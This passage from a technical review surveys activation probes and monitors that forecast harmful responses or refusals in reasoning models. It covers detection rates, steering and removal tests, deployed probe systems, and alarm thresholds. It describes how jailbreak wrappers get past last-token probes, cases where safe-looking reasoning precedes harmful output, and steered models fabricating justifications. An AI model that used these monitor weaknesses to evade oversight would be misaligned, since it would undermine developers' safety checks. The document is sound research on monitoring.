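The researchers trained probes on templates from each of four safety datasets and tested each probe on all four datasets. Doing this for seven models gave 112 combinations. They compared the curve classifier with the final value of the same curve.

| AUROC of the final value | Combinations | Average gain from the curve | Improved | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
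| Below 70 | 34 | +21.7 | 34 | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | +6.8 | 27 | 0 |
| 80 or more | 49 | 0.0 | 28 | 14 |

The curve therefore helps most where the static probe is weak, often because the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another. Where the static probe is already good, the curve is almost as likely to hurt as to help. It significantly improved results for 17 of those 49 combinations and significantly worsened them for 14.

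The curve classifier also has an advantage in training. The static probe was trained on templates to detect harmful conversations, whereas the classifier was trained on traces labelled with what the model did. Some of the 21.7-point difference may come from those labels instead of the shape of the curve.

However, better labels alone can't easily explain the result for Gemma-4-12B. With a probe trained on WildGuardMix, the final value scored 86.2 on that dataset's test set but 30.7 on another dataset, Aegis. A score below 50 means that harmful cases usually ranked below harmless ones. A classifier that learned from WildGuardMix to treat high final values as a sign of harm would also have ranked Aegis cases in the wrong order, but the curve classifier scored 80.2 there. Some other part of the curve must therefore have carried useful information. It could simply be the level at the end of the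 prompt, which the classifier also receives.

Across the seven models, the final value averaged 65.9 on Aegis. A curve classifier trained on WildGuardMix raised this to 81.6, and one trained on Aegis raised it to 89.7, both without changing the probe. Adapting a monitor to new data could therefore require only a few thousand labelled traces and a small classifier. But adapting it this way can reduce accuracy on other data. On WildGuardMix, the classifier trained on Aegis did worse than the final value alone for five of the seven models.

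The curve features transferred poorly between datasets when used to predict wrong answers in mathematics. Classifiers trained on school problems (GSM8K) and tested on competition problems (MATH), or the reverse, showed no gain over the static probe for the five Llama and Qwen models. The two Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on GSM8K, but the larger gain means that the static probe scored at most 43.4 for that model, which is worse than guessing.

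### Safe-looking traces before harmful responses

An activation monitor would be most valuable when a trace looks safe but the response is harmful, because a text monitor would probably let the response through. This mismatch occurred in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 such cases and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of safe responses.

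The static probe caught 38.4% of the harmful responses and the curve classifier 42.1%, or about 195 and 214 of the 508. Random flagging would have caught 5%, so both detectors found some real signal, but both missed more than half. The curve classifier did better in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.22 in two significance tests. The researchers say that they don't offer the result as evidence of an advantage. (A caption in the appendix still claims one for every model.)

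The two published examples suggest that these cases differ in how predictable the harmful response is from the trace. In one, a user asks Qwen3-4B for prank-call ideas. In the trace, the model plans to offer harmless ones, but its response suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. The model may not have settled on that idea until it was writing the response, in which case no monitor could have predicted it reliably from the trace. In the other example, a user tells Qwen3-14B to imagine it is an AI model studying cyberbullying and asks it for simulated messages that promote suicide. In the trace, the model plans realistic messages but writes that they must not actually be harmful. A careful reader of that trace could have foreseen the harmful response.

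The 40% figure is a poor measure of how well activations reveal a concealed intention, because some of these traces conceal nothing and others may come before the model makes the harmful choice. It is still the best available estimate of what these detectors add when the trace is misleading, and it is far less impressive than an AUROC above 90.

### Why single tokens work in other studies

Reading the last token worked poorly in these experiments, yet Chan and colleagues beat text monitors with a probe on single tokens, and Ri and colleagues predicted refusal from the first token of the trace. Yin and colleagues trained a probe on the final template token that was over 95% accurate at that position. These results are compatible because the studies used different methods.

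A probe's scores depend heavily on the position of the token it reads. Each of those three studies trained and tested its probe at one kind of position, either the end of a sentence, the end of the closing template, or the start of the trace. The token there is often a full stop or a fixed marker, so differences between activations mostly reflect the text before it. A template-trained probe is trained at the word "is", where the model is about to judge the content, but then has to work at the end of a trace. Yin and colleagues' probe gave very different scores when they moved it from the template to the middle of the trace.

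Training labels also matter. They can record whether a dataset conversation is harmful (a template label) or what the model did in its own run. Removing the template but keeping the dataset labels raised last-token AUROC from 70.5 to 78.7. Training on the model's own traces, labelled by its behaviour, raised it to 85.5, and to more than 91 for the two largest Qwen models. This last step changed both the text and the labels, so their separate effects are unknown.

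The choice of requests and scores also affects what counts as success. Yin and colleagues contrasted refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, which are easy to tell apart. Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, which makes the task harder. Their probe outperformed the text monitors, but its F1 of about 0.7 still leaves many errors and can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 72.

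A probe for harmful content needs pooling more than a probe for future behaviour does. A trace may describe a dangerous method in the middle and end with "Now I'll write this up clearly." Its last token contains little harmful content, so a content probe has to use evidence from earlier tokens. A probe trained on behaviour can use what the final activation indicates about the coming response. The results fit this explanation, since maximum pooling added 21.6 points with templates but 10.5 with the model's own traces. Pooling helps in both cases, but the paper's claim that it is necessary is too strong.

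### Labelling what each sentence does

Most of the labels discussed so far describe a whole response, but Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025) labelled individual sentences in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*. They collected traces from four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters responding to about 500 harmful prompts. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign up to three of 20 labels to each of 52,473 sentences. The labels include stating a legal concern, speculating about the user's motive, intending to refuse, and giving details of a harmful method.

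These models announce refusal far more often than compliance. Gemini found 5,304 sentences that stated an intention to refuse or act safely and only 168 that stated an intention to comply with the harmful request, although 7,221 sentences gave harmful details. A text monitor that flags only stated intentions to comply would therefore miss most of the harmful reasoning in this dataset.

The researchers used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, to measure how strongly each label was associated with the harmfulness of the final response. Suggesting a safe alternative had the strongest association with a less harmful response (−1.45), followed by intending to refuse (−1.36). Giving harmful details was associated with a more harmful response (+1.28). Legal and safety concerns had weaker associations (−0.32 and −0.42, respectively). This is consistent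 with the experience of the students who searched traces for words such as "illegal" and found them of little help.

These associations may overstate how well the labels predict an outcome, because Gemini also received the first five sentences of the final response when it labelled the trace. It could have labelled an ambiguous sentence differently after seeing whether the model complied. Differences between models may also contribute. Two of the four models produced 57% of the sentences but 84% of the harmful details and 89% of the expressions of uncertainty. Uncertainty had a d of +0.88, perhaps partly because the models that complied more also expressed more uncertainty.

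Chacón Menke and colleagues then looked for the behaviours in activations. They pooled the activations by averaging them over all the tokens in a sentence. For each label, they derived a direction from the difference between the average activations of sentences with and without it. They compared new activations with this direction by cosine similarity, as Concept Walk does. Middle layers separated the behaviours best. Directions based on sentences from all four models worked better than those based on the target model's sentences alone.

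Token-by-token scores along these directions were higher for several safety behaviours on a harmful prompt than on a request for gift ideas for a ten-year-old. But the direction for flagging a harmful prompt was also active at the start of the harmless trace, and the researchers saw the same pattern on other safe prompts. They suggest the model may screen every request at first, in which case an alarm based on the opening tokens would often be false. It also remains untested whether directions learned from visible behaviour can detect the same behaviour when the model doesn't write it down.

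### Detecting a behaviour and forecasting an outcome

An annotator can usually assign a behaviour label by reading the sentence in context, but an outcome label applies to a prefix and requires finding out what the model does next. To get outcome labels, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten continuations per prefix. Doing the same for every sentence in Chacón Menke and colleagues' dataset would take more than 520,000 continuations.

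The two kinds of label can differ. "This could hurt someone" expresses a safety concern wherever it occurs, but refusal might follow it 95% of the time in one trace and 10% in another. A detector that finds the concern in both traces is correct both times, but its output doesn't indicate which trace will end in refusal.

*Self-ReSET* (2026), a method for training models to recover from unsafe reasoning, uses a guardrail model to label the trace safe or unsafe after each token. It takes "unsafe" to mean that continuing from there would probably lead to an unsafe outcome. That is reasonable for a model that usually carries out the plans it describes. But if a model often works through a harmful plan and then rejects it, many of the "unsafe" labels would mispredict the outcome. Resampling from the flagged prefixes would measure how often this happens.

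Detection and forecasting also need scores that behave differently over time. *TRACE* (2026) monitors activations while a model generates its response, and its cumulative risk score can only rise. This makes sense for detection, because a later apology does not remove dangerous instructions the model has already given. A forecast must also be able to fall, because q falls when a model drops a harmful plan.

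The system of Chrabąszcz and colleagues combines the two tasks. Its template-trained probe detects harmful content, and its curve classifier learns how that signal relates to the model's later behaviour. The shape of the curve adds little when a harmful response follows a trace with little harmful content, perhaps because the probe has little to detect.

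## Whether the signal is the decision or only accompanies it

A probe that detects only the topic of a request can predict refusal well without finding the state that causes it. This may not matter to a developer who only wants an alarm for familiar requests. It matters when the requests change, because topic may then no longer predict refusal, and when someone hopes to change the outcome by changing the signal.

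### Prediction, steering and removal

Researchers have three tests for a direction in the activations. They can check whether it predicts the outcome on prompts that the probe never saw in training. They can steer, which means adding a multiple of the direction during generation to see whether the behaviour changes. Or they can remove the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. For a direction v of length 1, removal subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

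h′ = h − (h · v)v

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats successful steering as evidence that a direction is sufficient in some context, and successful removal as evidence that it is necessary under the tested conditions. Neither is conclusive, because steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the signal, and another part of the model may compensate for the removal on other inputs.

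A direction can pass the first two tests even though the model doesn't rely on it. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, A and B, and the model refuses whenever A + 2B exceeds 1.5. On ordinary requests, both numbers are 1 if the request is dangerous and 0 if it isn't.

| Case | A | B | A + 2B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |
| Dangerous request | 1 | 1 | 3 | Refuses |
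| Harmless request, 1 added to A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Complies |
| Harmless request, 2 added to A | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |
| Dangerous request, A removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Dangerous request, B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | Complies |

In ordinary use, B alone determines whether the model refuses. A stays between 0 and 1, so the sum is at least 2 when B is 1 and at most 1 when B is 0. A probe that uses only A still predicts every ordinary outcome. Adding 2 to A makes the model refuse a harmless request, but only because it pushes A to a value that no real request produces. Removing A leaves every ordinary outcome unchanged.

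A direction can also combine two parts that don't normally affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always 0. Suppose the input is 3, and the value along the direction halfway between the first two numbers is replaced with the value from a run with the input 5. The hidden numbers become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 + 3 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 3.

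Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which had to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Copying in values along one direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing all of that layer's activations slightly strengthened it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the preference fell by only 13.5%. They consider the residual stream, where most of the steering experiments on decisions take place, less prone to this problem.

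Ordinary probes seem to use a good deal of signal that has little effect on the model's later computation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions that most affect that computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama.

### Answers readable before the reasoning

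*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied the first two tests to five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to reason step by step before answering yes or no. The questions asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The probe used the last token before the reasoning. In separate runs, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer, and counted how often the model's answer changed. The ranges cover the five models.

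| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Changed by an ellipsis | Changed by a false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning generally improved accuracy the most. For example, reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. If the model has to work out an answer in writing, that answer may not exist beforehand for a probe to find.

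In the anachronism results, the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet a false argument overturned more than half of them in every model. So an answer can be highly predictable in ordinary runs and still depend on what the reasoning contains.

In the steering test, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer by adding multiples of the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. As a control, they pushed it equally hard in random directions perpendicular to the probe's. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than the control in every comparison. The paper shows the individual flip rates only as curves, but a conference abstract of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports flip rates of over 50%.

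That figure means little without the control, because a model so disrupted that it can only guess will give the other answer about half the time, and the random pushes did level off at around 50%. The gap between the two kinds of push is better evidence. It was largest in the two biggest models, where random pushes had less effect.

### Invented facts and false conclusions

After steering, the models often wrote reasoning to match the new answer. One model, steered towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then called the statement plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

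*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* argues that well-chosen false premises show a model reasoning competently towards a wrong answer, which wouldn't happen if steering merely broke its reasoning. But another check in the paper suggests that breakdown was also common. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, a language model classified 47 as having false premises and a valid conclusion, 40 as having true premises and an invalid conclusion, 108 as having both faults, and five as sound. Traces with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger.

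The experiment also can't show that the state before the reasoning caused the answer. The push began only after the last token of the prompt, so the activation that the probe used never changed. The push also continued through the tokens that stated the answer, where it could have favoured "yes" or "no" directly. That would explain how a model could reason correctly and then give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. The paper acknowledges this second problem and takes no position on whether steering changes an earlier commitment. Pushing only at the last token of the prompt would be a more direct test.

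In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering switched the model's choice to a different tool in 56 to 78% of held-out tool pairs. Steering in the last layer might simply raise the score of the new tool's name, so the researchers compared their steering direction, layer by layer, with one built from the weights that produce those names. They concluded that the model makes part of the choice before the output layer.

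Even if the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues think it more likely represents a general concept, such as plausibility or anachronism, than "my answer is no". Such a concept is enough to determine the answer once the question is known. When they looked at the words each direction most promotes, some fit the concept, including "impossible" for anachronisms, though the smaller Gemma model also produced unrelated words such as "vespa". A direction for danger could predict refusal in the same way, so the refusal score that Yin and colleagues used could be measuring danger rather than a decision to refuse.

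The results were much weaker for gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model in the study. Its probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace.

### Steering a reasoning model's choice of action

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the trace began, their probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Some of these predictions may be easy, because the list of available tools can be empty in one benchmark, When2Call, and a probe that detects an empty list will correctly predict that the model won't call a tool. The early predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the trace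 in just over 80% of cases.

The table shows how often steering reversed the decision, from the weakest push to the strongest, in 100 examples for each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% to 49% | 16% to 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% to 26% | 11% to 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% to 11% | 3% to 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% to 58% | 29% to 79% |

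An unrelated direction of similar size, taken from true-or-false questions, reversed no decisions at all. General disruption therefore can't easily explain the flips.

The strength of the push is harder to judge. According to the paper's formula, the researchers added 4 to 12 times the average difference between the two groups of activations, and up to 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. Adding that difference once should be enough to turn an average "no call" activation into an average "call" activation. If the formula is literal, pushes far outside the normal range often failed, and those that succeeded may have worked like adding 2 to A in the earlier example. But the researchers attribute the larger multiples to GLM's larger activations, which suggests that they may have rescaled the direction first.

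Steering was less effective without the trace. On When2Call, the strongest steering added tool calls in 62% of Qwen3-4B's examples with a trace and 29% without one. If the state before the trace had already determined the action, the trace should have made little difference. Because steering continued while the model was writing, some of its effect probably came through the text the model wrote.

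The steered traces often contained invented reasons for the new action. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool changed the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Two language models compared the traces before and after steering. Among the When2Call examples where steering added a tool call and both judges agreed on a label, they found invented facts or intentions in 53 of 58 examples for Qwen3-4B and 11 of 18 for GLM-Z1-9B. A person who read only these traces would have thought the invented reasons caused the action.

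### What removal can establish

In the two-number example, removing A exposed the mistake only because the table also shows what happens when B is removed. Without the result for B, a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't need information about whether the request is dangerous. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows how to catch this error. He trained small networks to track a property of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or how deeply the brackets are nested. After removing the direction that a probe had found, he trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy hardly changed, staying at 1.000 in one network and going from 0.987 to 0.988 in another, because the information was still available along other directions.

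Jiang then removed one direction after another until a new probe could do no better than chance or he reached a limit of 100 directions. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that they did not rely on the information the probe detected. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

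Most of Jiang's networks were small, and none of the tasks involved refusal. Removing every direction that a linear probe can use may also leave the information in a form that such probes miss. One network still solved its task even though a new probe did no better than chance. Jiang also found that the layer where a probe is most accurate need not be the one where removal does the most damage. In a 12-layer model tested on bracket nesting, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removal did the most damage at layer 7. Cox and colleagues chose their steering layer by probe accuracy, so they may have missed layers where steering works better.

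Removing a direction can still provide evidence that it causes a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with derailed responses at all 80 layers of a model, so that later layers couldn't restore it. Derailments fell from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 responses and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but not the behaviour. The direction therefore seems to cause most of the derailments, though not all. Removing refusal directions generally works less well in reasoning models than in chat models, perhaps because the written reasoning also influences whether they refuse.

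### Asking a second model to read the activations

Instead of training a probe for each outcome, researchers can use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about activations inserted into it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tried one on Qwen3-8B. In the test question, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

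As a check, Jo first gave the oracle activations from the words where the model was already recommending walking. When he asked what answer the model was going to give, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases. It was right in 7 when he asked what the model was recommending, and in 11 when he asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. The activations were the same each time. A researcher who tried only the first wording might have concluded that the activations contained no answer.

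When a question offers two options, the oracle usually picks one even if the activations have nothing to do with the question. On unrelated prompts about subjects such as recipes and philosophy, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases, so Jo gave more weight to "walk" readings. Just before the model stated its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of the 6 that ended in driving. Jo tentatively interprets this to mean that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

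The same results could also mean that the oracle was only detecting that the conversation concerned a very short trip. It answered "walk" at least as often when the model was about to recommend driving, so its answers didn't predict the outcome. Unrelated prompts about recipes can't rule this explanation out. Nearby words also had some influence. When "walk" but not "drive" appeared within 25 tokens, the oracle answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases. Jo shows that this can't account for all the readings, since most of the passages contained both words. He describes the results, which come from one question, one model and one layer, as preliminary.

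### When the evidence lies earlier in the prompt

A probe that works almost perfectly on ordinary prompts can fail on unusual ones. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes for three chat models on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. The probes use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. He then tested them on new harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, such as role play or special instructions, and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

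| Model | Plain harmful requests detected | Same requests in a jailbreak detected | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also raise more false alarms. Widening the probe's internal layer raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3.

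Doda argues that the evidence of harm lies at tokens before the last one. In 279 of the 696 jailbreaks that the probes missed, he could locate the original request within the prompt, and the probe gave a high score there every time. But when he took the highest score at any token, the probes flagged every jailbreak and every harmless prompt. They had been trained only on last tokens, so their scores elsewhere were unreliable. Taking the maximum worked well for Chrabąszcz and colleagues because they trained their probe to be used that way.

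A model of how activations change along the prompt did much better. Doda trained one version on plain harmful prompts and another on harmless ones, then checked which fitted a new prompt more closely. This caught 90 to 95% of the missed jailbreaks, with false alarms on 6 to 15% of the harmless prompts. The earlier activations therefore contain useful evidence, although Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished detector.

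The low score at the last token may have another cause. Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before the response mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, not whether the request is harmful. A successful jailbreak prevents the refusal, so a probe at that position could miss a harmful request because the model is about to comply. Doda's labels record whether the prompt was harmful, not what the model did, so they can't be used to distinguish this explanation from a failure to retain the evidence.

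Probes can also fail in a new domain, as they did between datasets of harmful requests, and a method that works for one model may not suit another. Doda's three models had almost the same accuracy on plain requests but differed by 23 percentage points on jailbreaks. Restricting probes to influential directions helped steering far more in Gemma than in Llama, so the share of a probe's signal that has little effect probably varies between model families. Jiang found that even within one type of network, the layers where information becomes readable depend on the task. A probe therefore needs to be tested on the model and the kinds of request it will have to handle, even if it does well on familiar prompts.

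### What no reading can foresee

Even a perfect probe would make some errors, because runs that share a prefix have the same activations there and differ only through later random sampling. In one of Jo's conditions, with no extra instructions and the trace turned on, 17 of 20 runs recommended walking. All 20 had the same activations at the end of the prompt, so no probe applied there could have identified the other three.

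At best, a reader can estimate the outcome probability, q, at a given prefix. If it has to predict a single outcome, it will be right with probability at most max(q, 1 − q), and more training data or a better choice of layer cannot raise that limit. Readers should therefore report probabilities, and researchers should judge them by how well calibrated those probabilities are. Counting every unexpected outcome as an error would penalise even the best possible forecast.

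This limit disappears once the outcome is locked, or if the model always picks the most likely token. Without random draws, q is always 0 or 1, and any remaining errors come from the reader. But such a run doesn't show what users will get from a model that samples its answers. In all ten of Jo's runs without sampling, the model recommended walking, but with sampling it occasionally recommended driving in response to some of the same prompts.

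## Acting on an early warning

A developer who gets a forecast of harm partway through a trace can stop the model, send the case to a more thorough check, insert a safety reminder into the trace, or wait and look again after more text. The choice depends on how often the forecast is right, how much damage a missed case would do, and how soon the model's output will take effect.

### How often an alarm is right

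Harmful responses are rare in ordinary use, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of traces lead to a harmful response, and a detector catches 40% of these with a false-positive rate of 5%, about what Chrabąszcz and colleagues achieved on safe-looking traces. Out of 10,000 traces, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 535 alarms, or 7.5%, are right. In general, with a share π of harmful cases, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f,

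share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If only one trace in 1,000 is harmful, the share of alarms that are right falls from 7.5% to 0.8%. With the original number of harmful traces, catching all 100 would raise the share only to 17%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.4% for half of the alarms to be right at the original detection rate.

Stopping the model at every alarm would block 495 harmless answers to prevent 40 harmful ones. That makes sense only if a harmful answer does at least 12 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one, which may be true of instructions for a nerve agent but not of a tasteless joke.

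A more resource-intensive second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless responses blocked, while running on only the 5% of traces that the first detector flags. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, the system blocks 36 harmful responses and about 5 harmless ones. It can't recover the 60 harmful cases that the first detector missed, so a detector that only triggers a second check should have a low threshold. The calculation assumes that the second check doesn't fail on the same cases as the first.

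### Waiting for more of the trace

Waiting usually improves the forecast. Chan and colleagues' probe, for example, became steadily more accurate as it received more of the trace. In a chat product that hides the trace, waiting until the end also exposes nobody to harm, because the user hasn't received anything yet. In the example above, stopping every flagged trace a fifth of the way through would save only about 4% of the reasoning tokens. An early alarm is more useful for starting a slow check while the model is still reasoning, so that the result is ready before the response begins.

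Lead time matters more when users can read the trace as it appears, or when the model can act. If an agent calls tools during its reasoning, the warning has to come before the next call. The developer could set a lower alarm threshold for calls that delete files than for calls that read them, and could respond to an alarm by asking the user for confirmation.

Waiting helps most while the outcome is still open. Once it is locked, more text is useful only to an imperfect detector.

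### Many checks on one trace

A monitor that checks a trace after every sentence has many chances to raise a false alarm. With 50 independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmless traces that set off at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Real checks on the same trace are not independent, because successive prefixes share most of their text. The total false positive rate stays at 1% if the same harmless traces set off all 50 checks, but reaches 50% if no harmless trace sets off more than one. You can therefore infer very little about the whole system's error rate from the error rate of a single check.

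The developer could safely lower the false-alarm rate for each check to 0.02%, since 50 × 0.02% = 1%. But when false alarms overlap, this threshold is stricter than necessary and needlessly misses harmful cases. A better method is to set one threshold for the whole trace. The developer runs all the checks on a large set of harmless traces, records the highest score in each trace, and chooses the value that only 1% of these maxima exceed. This accounts for the correlation between checks without measuring it. The set has to be large, because with 1,000 harmless traces only ten lie above the threshold. A target of 0.05% would require 20,000 traces to leave the same number.

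The traces must also have realistic lengths, because a longer text offers more chances for a high score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how large this effect can be. The researchers used short prompts to train probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but some test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code added around an ordinary request or an attack.

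| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned weights (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging dilutes a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, while taking the maximum lets a single odd token cause an alarm. A version with 20 separate maxima flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over short stretches first and then taking the highest result avoided most of both problems. (The paper's text says that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but its main results show almost the opposite problem, with no false alarms and many missed attacks.)

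### Probes in deployed systems

The work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as a rise of ten percentage points in missed attacks. This choice particularly disadvantages people who ask legitimate security questions. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of their short prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones.

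They also combined the probe with a language model using two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to the language model. When it sent about 8% of cases, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

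Anthropic's system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, uses a probe differently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange as the model writes. A high score sends the exchange to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

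final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Fewer than one escalation in 100 would have ended in a refusal, so a first-stage alarm shouldn't block a response by itself. Combining the probe with the classifier works partly because their errors are less similar than those of two separate classifiers.

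The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for its final system, which is lower than the 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025 but slightly higher than the 0.036% and 0.038% for two intermediate versions. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the compute of the previous two-stage version. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous version. At the earlier rate, they would have found only 1.7 on average, so finding one is consistent with no improvement.

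Cunningham and colleagues also trained their probe in a way that sacrifices some early warning. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one of them later turns harmful. Because the labels describe whole exchanges, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening. That is the right forecast if the two continuations are equally likely. But a single alarm blocks the rest of the response, so an alarm on the opening would block the harmless exchange too. To avoid this, they average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at each position t by

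wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions s. If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. A low score on the opening of a harmful exchange then adds almost nothing to the training error, so the probe can wait until harmful content appears. The averaging also keeps one unusual token from causing an alarm.

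Neither system acts on a forecast of what a reasoning model will do. Google's study covers only user prompts and does not investigate flagging a response partway through. Anthropic's probe runs while the model writes, but it detects harmful content that is already present. These deployments show that probes are accurate enough, and use little enough compute, to select cases for a closer check, but they don't show that a developer can rely on early predictions from a trace.

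### Reminding the model about safety

Instead of blocking a response, a developer can add text to the trace and let the model reconsider. Ri and colleagues tested three such methods on the four models from their study of refusal.

- **SafePath** starts every trace with a short sentence about thinking of safety first.
- **PSR** pauses every 32 tokens and asks the model whether its text is harmful. If the answer is yes, it discards those tokens and samples new ones, with at most four such checks per prompt.
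- **SafeRemind** watches the entropy of the next token, H = −Σ p ln p, which is low when the model strongly favours one token. When H falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average over the last ten tokens, the method adds a sentence asking whether the request could involve harmful content. It does this up to three times.

The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

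| Model | No reminder | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

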